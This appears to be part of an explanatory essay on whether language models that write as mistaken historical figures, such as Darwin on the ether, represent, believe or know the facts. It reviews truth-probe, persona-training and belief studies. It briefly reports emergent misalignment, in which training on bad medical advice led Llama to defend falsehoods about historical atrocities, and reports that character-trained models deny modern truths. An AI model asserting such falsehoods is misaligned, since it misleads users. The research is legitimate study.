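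Researchers have trained many models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several. Some are meant to keep hindsight out of economic and financial forecasts. ChronoGPT, for example, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Others have much earlier cutoffs, such as Ranke-4B, whose versions stop at dates between 1913 and 1946. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on text from before 1931.

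Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They measured its loss on descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and did the same for talkie and other models whose training text ends at a set date. Each model's loss began to rise for events around its cutoff date and stayed higher for later ones. A modern model's loss hardly changed with the date of the event. The models with cutoffs therefore seem to lack most knowledge of later events. They do have a little, and TypewriterLM could produce some information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918, because its training text included later volumes of series that had started before 1913.

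Luo and colleagues also compared dated and modern models on everyday passages about subjects such as cooking and fishing, in which a model has to choose the most sensible continuation. They then had another model rewrite the passages in an older style:

| Model | Modern wording | Older wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM (text up to 1913) | 36.2% | 40.0% |
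| talkie (text up to 1930) | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The older wording raised the scores of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 and lowered those of the modern models, while talkie's small gain could have been chance. Qwen3-4B still had the highest score. But the researchers chose subjects that have changed little over time, so the results concern style and general ability. They don't show how well any model predicts a writer who is wrong about a fact.

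Comparing a dated and a modern model's loss on physicists' writing about the ether would not settle the question either. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that no available model differs from a dated one only in where its training text stops. Modern models have usually learnt from far more text, in a different style and from different sorts of writers. Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1930 doesn't solve the problem, because it has to suppress later knowledge that a dated model lacks, and that knowledge can still affect what it writes.

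A fair test would train two models of the same size on the same old texts, but give only one of them additional documents that correct a particular error. Researchers could then compare the models' losses on the words that express that error in writing by authors from the same period who were left out of the training data. If the storage argument is right, the corrections should not lower the loss on an error that everyone made, but they might lower it on an error that only some authors made, because representing the truth could help a model tell the two groups apart.

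The equivalent for schoolwork would be a model trained only on the answers of pupils who follow a faulty rule. Krestnikov's models come close, but their training data also included a correct solution to every problem. A model trained only on the pupils' answers could learn to answer 45 for 52 − 17 without needing to compute the correct answer, 35.

A model might work out a correct fact from what it has read, even if the correction was kept out of its training text. According to Yakura and colleagues, researchers build dated models partly to see whether the models can rediscover later ideas. Rediscovery is unlikely to be a problem for the ether yet, because GPT-1900 has probably not discovered relativity. Luo and colleagues found that it answers only 36.7% of a set of easy school science questions correctly.

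## What tests of language models show about mistaken characters

The training data of a modern language model, unlike that of GPT-1900, includes the fact that the ether doesn't exist. The model can still produce the claim that light travels through the ether when it writes as Charles Darwin in 1882. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model in such a role still represents the claim as false. They mainly used Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and repeated the central tests on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

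### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word. A truth probe takes the list for the end of a statement, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. To train their probes, Sturgeon and colleagues ran 800 true and 800 false statements through a model. A standard statistical procedure then adjusted the weights until true statements tended to score high and false ones low. Training the probe doesn't change the model, and the probe receives only the numbers, not the words.

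Researchers call the direction defined by the weights a truth direction, because a statement's score rises when the model's numbers change in that direction. Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so the researchers also used a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

They chose 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, ranging from Herodotus and Thucydides to Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon. The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a radio engineer of the 1930s. Another language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each persona. In a summary of the study, Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

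| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False | The ether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two groups of falsehoods, which cover similar topics. A probe that responded only to truth would give both groups low scores. If the probe instead responded to what Darwin would say, it would score claims about the ether much higher than the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

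### Fine-tuning and character training

A prompt describing the persona was enough to make Llama answer as that person whenever the researchers asked for its name, birthplace or occupation. They also tried two stronger methods, fine-tuning and character training. For fine-tuning, they trained the model further on 300 answers written in character. For character training, they wrote a short account of the persona's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained the model on descriptions of itself written as the persona.

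Researchers tested how firmly a model held to a false claim by inserting the claim into a conversation as the model's own previous remark, then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the answer defended the claim. In a separate test, the researchers asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

These are the results for falsehoods that the personas believed:

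| Training and model | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Llama | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Fine-tuning, Qwen | +0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Character training, Llama | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Character training, Qwen | +0.089 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

After fine-tuning, the models spoke fluently as their personas, but their truth scores hardly changed and they usually backed down when challenged. In one conversation, the fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the ether, saying "I confess I am no physicist". He stayed in character, so the retraction doesn't mean the model had forgotten its role.

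The shifts for the two types of training are not strictly comparable. The fine-tuning figure is the change in the score of the believed falsehoods, while the character training figure is how much more that score rose than the score of falsehoods the personas would have rejected. Llama's +0.124 also comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the believed falsehoods rose 0.201 more than the rejected ones after character training, and the difference was within 0.04 of zero after fine-tuning. Character training therefore moved the scores more, but the first column makes the comparison look more precise than it is.

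On Llama, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, a rise of 0.05 that implies a score of about 0.38 beforehand. Truths that people of the time accepted scored 0.86 after fine-tuning. Many superseded theories sound plausible, and they seem to have scored well above ordinary falsehoods on the probe before the model took on any persona.

Character training also lowered the probe scores of truths that the personas would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin, by 0.146 more than those of truths accepted at the time. In a separate test, the trained Llama models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The fall in scores appeared only when the researchers trained a new probe on each character-trained model, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in behaviour.

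For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Llama, the training shifted probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by +0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider set. The probes can therefore detect larger changes than those seen after fine-tuning on a persona.

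### Why a small shift can look like strong protection

Sturgeon and colleagues also report that taking on a persona strongly "protects" the falsehoods that the persona believed. Fine-tuning produced a protection gap of +0.93 at layer 56, which is hard to square with a shift of only +0.05 until one looks at what happened to the other statements. At layer 30, the raw scores changed as follows:

| Statements | With a persona prompt | After fine-tuning |
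|---|---|---|
| False, but the persona believed them | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and the persona would have rejected them | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True, and accepted at the time | −1.61 | −1.00 |

Every score fell, but the scores of the believed falsehoods fell least. The protection gap after fine-tuning in this table is 1.60, almost entirely because the scores of the rejected falsehoods fell by 1.67. The gap is in raw units, while +0.05 is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.93 doesn't mean that a claim moved nearly all the way from false to true.

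Another reason to be careful with the layer 30 figures is that the researchers trained the probe on plain text but used it on statements in a chat format. When they checked it on new statements in that format, it separated true from false well at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The table shows how a large gap can arise, but the layer 56 figures are better evidence about truth.

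Another probe separated the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction. The model therefore carried information about which falsehoods suited a persona separately from the information that the truth probe used. So the protection doesn't seem to come from a probe that has simply learnt what the persona would say.

### A character's belief and the facts of the story

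Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) had already looked for a similar separation using stories based on the false-belief task. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. They added a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained one probe to detect whether the sentence was true and another to detect whether Noor believed it.

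They trained these probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, an early chat model with about 7 billion parameters. Attention heads pass information from one word to another. Many heads carried information about what was in the pitcher. For most heads, the probes predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but for a group in the middle layers, they were over 80% accurate.

The probe probably succeeded because the heads had already combined the signal for the milk with the signal for what Noor saw. Her belief matches the facts if she saw the swap and is the reverse if she didn't. A probe that only adds up weighted numbers can't perform that reversal on two separate signals, so it is unlikely to have worked out her belief for itself.

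Noor's story states the facts, so the model only had to keep track of what it had just read. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied facts that models had to know or work out. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a question contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. They fine-tuned each of eight models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

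In one set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Given 24 + 13, Alice accepts 37 and Bob accepts 47, so his answer is offset from the correct one. In another set, the model has to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob decides by checking whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", so one can predict his answer without knowing the right one.

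Mallen and colleagues trained a probe only on questions with Alice's name. The model's answers to those questions were normally correct, so the probe could have learnt to read either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. They then tested it on questions with Bob's name, where the two differed. In the middle layers, the probe usually followed the correct answer. Their best method covered 89% of the distance between a probe that followed Bob's answers and one that followed the truth. It still covered 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

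In layers nearer the output, the probes followed the correct answer less consistently. But when the researchers trained a probe on correct answers in Bob's own questions, it could still recover the correct answer from the final layer almost as well as it could for Alice's questions. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on recurrent networks, a different design of language model.

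The role-play study extends this work to characters whose errors follow no single known rule. Fine-tuning a model to write in Darwin's voice teaches it much more than how to make one kind of arithmetic error, but the truth scores of the claims Darwin got wrong changed little.

### What the probes may be detecting

A probe can score well on its own test without detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a set of truth probes for an earlier Meta model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science. When the researchers negated statements like these, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

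A probe that mostly ignored the word "not" would do badly here, because it would tend to give a statement and its negation the same answer. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. They accept that more varied training might produce better probes, but their results show that success on simple statements isn't enough.

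They also tested a method that needs no statements labeled true or false. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as their probabilities of being true should. But the property "contains no negation" also meets this condition, because it holds for exactly one sentence in each pair. The probes usually found that property instead of truth, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

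Levinstein and Herrmann object more generally that a probe might detect whether a statement is commonly believed or asserted in textbooks, instead of whether it is true. This is a case of the disjunction problem. Researchers have to train probes on statements they are sure are true or false, and other people mostly agree with them about these statements. The method that uses no labels has the same problem, because the probabilities that a claim is and isn't commonly believed also add up to 1.

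Tests with historical personas can't show whether a model represents the truth or only current opinion. The ether theory is false and hardly anyone believes it today, so a probe for current opinion would give it a low score, just as a probe for truth would. The role-play study therefore shows only that a model can speak as Darwin while keeping something like the modern view of light. Researchers could separate truth from current opinion by using personas who hold popular misconceptions, such as someone today who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The model would then have to represent the fact correctly even though most of the writers it learnt from had it wrong.

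Probes' truth readings also change with the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models questions with supporting or contradicting statements before the answer. One question was whether New York's shortest period of daylight comes in December or June, and a supporting statement was that New York lies in the northern hemisphere. As is desirable in a system that reasons, relevant statements moved the probes' readings in the expected direction.

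Irrelevant statements also shifted the probes' readings. For some probes trained on answers with no preceding text, an unrelated statement shifted the reading about as much as the relevant one did, and even a string of random characters could have an effect of similar size. Probes trained on answers that followed a relevant statement were less sensitive to irrelevant text, but Schouten and colleagues still found sizeable effects.

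Some of the changes in the role-play study may come from having any text before the statements, rather than from the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues checked this on Llama by putting 32 questions and answers of different kinds before the statements. Again at layer 30, the protection gap was +0.88 with facts from the persona's own life, +0.67 with facts from other personas' lives, and +0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects. On Qwen, only facts from the persona's own life produced a positive gap, so the effect of irrelevant text differs between models.

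### Whether the prediction uses the truth

Even a perfect truth probe would not show whether the model uses the correct answer to predict Bob, because the model may have worked out that answer only because it also had to answer as Alice. The probes that Joshi and colleagues used on their usually mistaken author have the same limitation.

The results of Mallen and colleagues make this a real possibility. When they trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, their best method covered 81% of the distance to the truth for addition and 86% for the task with the two sentences. The probe could read the correct answer about equally well in both tasks, even though Bob's error builds on that answer only in addition. We therefore can't infer how much the prediction depends on the truth from how easily a probe can find it.

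Levinstein and Herrmann describe a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can make good forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says. These forecasts come entirely from the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he doesn't act on them. Similarly, a probe may turn a model's numbers into correct answers that the model never uses. This is why the earlier definition of representing requires the model to use the information.

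To find out whether a model uses a fact, researchers have to change the model's representation of that fact and see whether the character's answers change. For example, they could replace the activity that represents 37 with the activity that represents 38 while the model that answers as Bob processes 24 + 13. The model should then accept 38 when asked as Alice. If it doesn't, the replacement failed to change the model's representation of the sum. If the model also accepts 48 when asked as Bob, Bob's answer depended on the correct sum.

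If Bob still accepts 47, the model must have another way to get his answer. For example, it could raise the first digit of 24 by one to get 34, then add 13, much as someone can predict Ben's behavior by reading his watch.

Researchers could apply the same method to Darwin by weakening whatever represents the ether as unreal and measuring how probable the model then makes his sentence about it. If the sentence became less probable, the model had been using the truth to help predict it. No change would suggest that the model wasn't using the truth, and a rise would suggest that the truth had been making the prediction worse. Researchers would also need to try random changes of the same size, since almost any disturbance could alter what a model writes.

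Researchers have already run parts of this test. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, Kenneth Li and others showed in 2023 that shifting a model's activity along a truth direction makes its answers more truthful. So a model can use such a direction when it answers for itself. Schouten and colleagues shifted the activity for a supporting statement as if that statement were less true, and the truth reading for the conclusion fell by up to about ten percentage points. This is evidence that a model uses the direction to reason from one statement to another, but they measured the effect with the same direction, not by what a character would say.

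Zhu and colleagues came closest to the case of a mistaken character. They altered Mistral's activity and then asked which of two things the character believed. Their results for stories like Noor's were:

| Change to the model's activity | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| In a random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
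| Towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from the facts | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards the belief and away from the facts | 85% | 66% | 58% |

When a character was mistaken, the unaltered Mistral model usually answered with the facts instead of the character's belief. Strengthening the model's representation of the belief didn't help on its own, but weakening its representation of the facts did, and a direction that combined the two changes doubled its accuracy on false beliefs. The facts had apparently been interfering with its predictions, as they did for the patient WBA.

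Part of the improvement may come from a bias towards whichever answer was false, because pushing the model away from the facts also made it less accurate when the character was right. Such a bias can't explain all of the improvement, since the share of stories in which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. The evidence from DeepSeek-7B, another model of similar size, is weaker. The combined change raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories in which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

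The direction that Zhu and colleagues had found for beliefs also helped with questions about what the mistaken character would do next, raising Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40%. However, all these stories state the relevant facts, and the model only had to choose between two answers. Sturgeon and colleagues studied facts that the model had stored and characters who spoke freely, but they measured the truth scores without altering them. Their results therefore don't show whether Llama used what it had stored about the ether to write Darwin's sentence.

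Sturgeon and colleagues do report one link between the scores and a model's answers. Fine-tuned models defended about 7% of the believed falsehoods whose truth scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The pattern held when the researchers used the change in each score instead of the score itself, so the link isn't only due to some claims sounding more plausible than others. But it doesn't show that the models use what the scores measure, because something else could have raised both a claim's score and how often the models defended it.

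### When the truth gets in the way

Mistral is a small, old model, and larger ones have handled other people's mistakes better. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly identified what the mistaken character believed in 98% of cases, but correctly predicted the character's next action in only 81%. Models can do worse when the mistaken person is the user.

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 language models with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief, and published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the most recent models were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones. But Pablo Haya, an expert the centre consulted, reports that every model did much worse at recognising a false belief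 that the user stated in the first person.

Suppose Ann tells a chat assistant that she believes her train leaves at 9:10 and asks whether she believes this. The assistant can correctly answer yes without any information about trains. An assistant with the new timetable may reply that the train leaves at 9:40, which is correct but doesn't answer her question. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, another of the experts, thinks models should first register what the speaker believes and then check whether it is true.

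The result doesn't establish that these models can't represent a user's false belief. Developers train assistants to correct mistakes, so an assistant may avoid saying anything that sounds like agreement. Carrasco-Farré notes that putting the belief in the first person is enough to make many models answer incorrectly. If representing the correct fact were enough to prevent a model from attributing a false belief, it should matter much less who held the belief. Several generations of models have since succeeded those in the study, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1.

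KaBLE tests what an assistant says about a mistaken person. The role-play study offers evidence that the truth can also affect what a model says when it plays such a person. After fine-tuning, Llama defended 64.9% of the true claims that its personas accepted, compared with 14.2% of the false ones. People don't know which of their sincere beliefs are false, so if Darwin was equally sure of a true claim and a false one, and had equally good reasons for both, he should have defended them equally well against a doubter.

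If the real people would have defended their false beliefs as often as their true ones, the model predicted their next statements poorly. Assigning a 14.2% chance to their standing by a false belief would give an average log loss of 1.9 bits, compared with 0.9 bits for assigning 64.9%. In that case, representing the correct facts would have done little to stop the model from stating the error, but would have made it abandon the error too readily.

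Some of the difference may accurately reflect the characters. The prompt described Darwin as modest and careful about speculation, and he may well have been surer of natural selection than of the ether. People often have better evidence for their true beliefs than for their false ones. To distinguish this from a leak, researchers would have to compare true and false claims that each person held with equal confidence.

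Character training made the models hold much more firmly to their personas' errors, and Llama then defended 62% of those errors. But it also defended 13.5% of the falsehoods that the real people behind the personas would have rejected, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning.

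## Whether a system that predicts errors knows the facts

A language model can write as Darwin that light travels through the ether and explain in another conversation that there is no ether. Concluding that the model knew the truth while writing as Darwin would require three inferences: from predicting the error to representing the fact Darwin missed, from representing that fact to believing it, and from believing it truly to knowing it.

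Any of these steps can fail. A book of popular misconceptions may list the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, with the correct fact beside it. A reader can use the book to predict the mistake and to learn the truth, but nobody would say that the book knows the truth.

### From prediction to representation

Predicting a mistake correctly is weak evidence that the predictor represents the truth. If the speaker copied an old source or follows a faulty rule, the predictor needs only that source or rule to predict the mistake. Similarly, someone who can see Ben's watch can predict what time he will say without knowing the real time. To determine whether a predictor represents the truth, we have to look at how it gets its answer.

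Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activity inside a system represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun:

- **Information:** the activity carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

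In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT stands for parts of speech, affects how it classifies the sentence and can be wrong. Harding doesn't present these conditions as a complete definition, and they apply to parts of a system, not to the beliefs of the system as a whole.

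Harding's conditions also depend on the task. Suppose one of Mallen and colleagues' models uses the correct sum of 24 and 13 to answer as Alice, but answers as Bob by raising the first digit of 24 and adding 13. Even if a probe can read 37 in both cases, her conditions imply that the model's activity represents the correct sum only when the model answers as Alice. To test whether a model uses information, she proposes removing it from the model's activity.

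*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes the concept less general, and so less useful for explaining what a model does. If the same activity stands for 37 whenever it occurs, it seems odd to say that it stops doing so when the question names Bob. But to answer the question about mistaken speakers, we need to know what the model used to predict Bob's answer, and Harding's version requires us to check this. We could also say that the model represents the correct sum in general, and ask separately whether it uses that sum to predict Bob's answer.

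The same critic would drop the third condition. Harding includes it because misrepresentation is supposed to explain a system's failures, just as representation explains its successes. This doesn't hold for someone predicting errors. Ann's brother predicts her answer correctly because he wrongly represents the train as leaving at 9:10. If he learnt the new time without learning which timetable she had read, he would probably do worse. An accurate state helps only with some tasks. The condition is still useful for telling a representation from a trace, such as the rings in a tree stump.

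### From representation to belief

A system can represent something without believing anything, and Dretske thought the bacterium in his example did so. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for deciding whether a model's internal state is enough like a belief. The table's last column shows how a state that marks statements about trains as true or false could fail each one.

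| Standard | What it requires | How the state could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs | It marks the old departure times as true as often as the new ones |
| Coherence | It is consistent, survives rewording and works for combinations of sentences | It marks "leaves at 9:40" as true and "leaves at twenty to ten" as false |
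| Uniformity | The same state works across different subjects | It works for trains but not for planets |
| Use | The model uses it as a belief to decide what to write | Nothing the model writes about catching a train depends on it |

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction marking truth could differ even between closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later research found one truth direction that carries over to new subjects and another that depends on whether the sentence is negative.

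Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with the example of someone who is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change the model's internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as people use a belief.

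It is harder to say whether a model knows a fact that it uses only to work out someone else's error. Suppose a predictor takes the real time, 3:00, adds ten minutes and expects Ben to say "3:10". It doesn't matter that the calculation ends in a false statement, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as they help someone who tells the truth. For example, a man who wants his rival to miss a train has to know when it leaves so that he can tell him a later time.

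Whether a predictor knows the facts depends on whether it could use them for anything else. The deceiver can use the same belief to catch the train himself. By contrast, a machine in a bakery might add three days to today's date and print the result on each loaf. Its date can be wrong, but few people would say that the machine believes today is Tuesday, because it can't use the date for anything else, such as deciding whether the shop should be open. A predictor who believes that it is 3:00 can do more than add ten minutes. He can tell a stranger the time, and he can work out that Ben will turn up ten minutes early for a 3:30 meeting.

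If a system can use a fact only to predict one person's mistakes, its representation of that fact falls short of a belief. The case that a model believes the fact is stronger if the same representation also guides its answers to direct questions, combines with other facts and changes when the model reads good evidence against it.

Even wide use might not be enough. Friedman and Duede suggest that models may only accept claims, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense of treating them as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes them. A barrister, for example, can argue on the basis that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas what people accept can change with the stakes. Friedman and Duede argue that present probes are too crude to tell belief from acceptance, so researchers should vary the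 evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the model does.

This test would be inconclusive if a model's answers changed with the situation. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so a person can have a fact available in one setting but not in another. A model that used the truth about light when answering as an assistant but not when answering as Darwin could have a fragmented belief rather than an acceptance.

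Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence is much better for representation than for belief. They take five conditions from leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes of the model's activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all.

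But they also think that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's writing is consistent enough that the best explanation of it is that the model is trying to achieve some goal. They find some support for this in how models play games, but regard the evidence as inconclusive.

### From belief to knowledge

Knowing something takes more than a true belief, because a belief can be true by luck. Suppose a clock stopped yesterday at three, and someone who hasn't noticed looks at it at three today. She has a true belief about the time, but she doesn't know what time it is. Most philosophers accept this sort of verdict, although they disagree about which kinds of luck rule out knowledge.

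Ann's neighbour has the same problem. He is mistakenly sure that her train leaves at 9:25, so he concludes that she is wrong to think it leaves at 9:10. His conclusion is true, but he would have drawn it even if the timetable had never changed, so he doesn't know that she is wrong. The passer-by who read the notice on the platform does know that she is wrong, although he can't say when the train leaves. Knowing that someone is mistaken therefore doesn't require knowing the correct fact.

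A language model's beliefs can be true by luck, depending on its training text. If a system stores whatever most writers say, and the writers make their mistakes independently, like the fifty authors in the earlier example, its beliefs are very reliable. If the writers all copied from one writer, the majority is wrong as often as that writer is. The system may still know things in that case, just as people can know things by relying on one good newspaper. But on questions where many writers repeat a popular myth, the majority may be right only about half the time, so even a true belief the system has on one of these questions is largely a matter of luck.

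A model's overall record is therefore weak evidence of whether it knows a particular fact. It might get 99% of questions about capital cities right but do no better than chance on questions that mislead most people. Misinformed speakers often miss facts that many people get wrong, so researchers would have to measure the model's reliability on questions about such facts.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, given its evidence. But developers control nearly everything a model reads, so they could trick it into having reasonable but false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy instead because researchers can test it more easily and because true beliefs explain success better. However, a belief can be accurate by luck. Suppose a developer invents a departure time for every train in the country, and the time invented for Ann's train,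 9:40, happens to be correct. A model that learnt from this text would have a true and perhaps reasonable belief about her train, but it wouldn't know when the train leaves.

Here is how three predictors do on each step:

| Predictor | Represents the missed fact? | Believes it? | Knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has only the old timetable and predicts Ann's answer | No | No | No |
| Someone who reads the real time from a clock and adds ten minutes to predict Ben's answer | Yes | Yes, if he would also rely on that time himself | Yes, if he believes it and the clock is reliable |
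| A language model that denies the ether when asked plainly and affirms it as Darwin | Probably when asked plainly, but its use of the fact as Darwin is untested | Disputed | If it believes it, probably, because modern sources on the ether are reliable |

Someone who reads Ben's watch without knowing it is fast can predict that Ben will say "3:10" just as well as the person who added ten minutes to the real time. But the watch reader has a false belief about the time, and no record of their predictions would show which of them knew the real time.

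### Encyclopedias and libraries

Shanahan compares language models to encyclopedias, which contain knowledge but don't know anything. The comparison fits a model that can produce both Darwin's view of light and the modern one, since an encyclopedia can also describe both.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine a similar view, which they call bibliotechnism, that language models, like libraries or printing presses, pass on what people have written without adding any meaning of their own. New sentences aren't a serious problem for this view, because they can inherit their meaning from the human texts behind them. Lederman and Mahowald think a harder problem arises when a model makes up a name for something new and goes on using it, because no earlier writer gave that name its meaning. One explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to that thing, which a library couldn't do.

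The comparison with an encyclopedia also fits less well when a model has to work something out. An encyclopedia can't use its article on arithmetic to add 24 and 13, or combine its articles on Caesar and Boadicea to predict where Charles will say that they met. A model can do such things, which shows that it uses what it has stored. Using stored information is part of what belief requires, but the bakery machine also does some arithmetic.

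In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says his caution applied mainly to simple systems that only exchange text. It isn't useful to ask such a system whether a particular pot is full of water, because it cannot check. He thinks it is most natural to talk of belief in creatures that change their behaviour when they learn something from the world, and that such talk becomes more appropriate as systems gain the ability to process images, retrieve web pages or run programs. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he suggests thinking of simpler conversational agents as playing the role of something that has beliefs.

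On this view, an assistant more plausibly has beliefs if it can look up Ann's train on the railway's website and change its answer when the timetable changes. Many assistants can now do this, but it would do little to improve their predictions about Ann if they already know which timetable she read. So a feature that makes a system more plausibly a believer does not always make it a better predictor.

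### Belief as what predicts behaviour

Interpretationists have a more direct way to decide whether a model has beliefs. According to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, the system doesn't need a particular kind of inner state.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the models had to decide whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, they read part of a game in which players try to work out which of them is the werewolf. In the social science cases, the models had to say which of two conditions in an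 experiment would produce the higher average result.

For each case, the researchers asked a model sixteen separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, such as that a certain player was the werewolf. The other thirteen asked for a decision that should depend on that likelihood, such as whether to vote the player out. Twelve of these decisions formed four matched sets of three. In one set, the versions were:

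- act if the probability is above one third;
- take a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't;
- act on the basis that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

Someone who wants the best average result should act in all three versions once the probability is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers. They interpreted *z* as how strongly the model believed that the event would happen or was the case. For decisions, their formula is

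log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*.

They estimated α and β separately for each decision and kept β above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For example, if β is 2 and the model is equally likely to act or not when *z* is one third, it will act 80% of the time when *z* is one half and 20% of the time when *z* is one fifth.

The researchers estimated *z* from the questions about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored each prediction by how often it put pairs of cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

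The researchers also fitted the formula to two of the areas and applied it to the third, and their predictions for the best models were still accurate. Weaker models were often less likely to act when the question described the action as a bet, but the strongest showed little sign of this.

Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out that bets reveal people's beliefs because people want the money, but a model can't receive a payment and may not care about one. The strongest models nevertheless took bets that matched the probabilities they gave, which partly answers this worry about studying beliefs through behaviour. They may have followed the instructions as if the points mattered, but even that would require something that guided all the answers in much the same way.

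Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their test also covers only one-off decisions, not long conversations or plans. Most importantly for the inference from belief to knowledge, it doesn't check whether a model's beliefs are true. A model that was consistently sure that the wrong player was the werewolf could score as well as one that was right.

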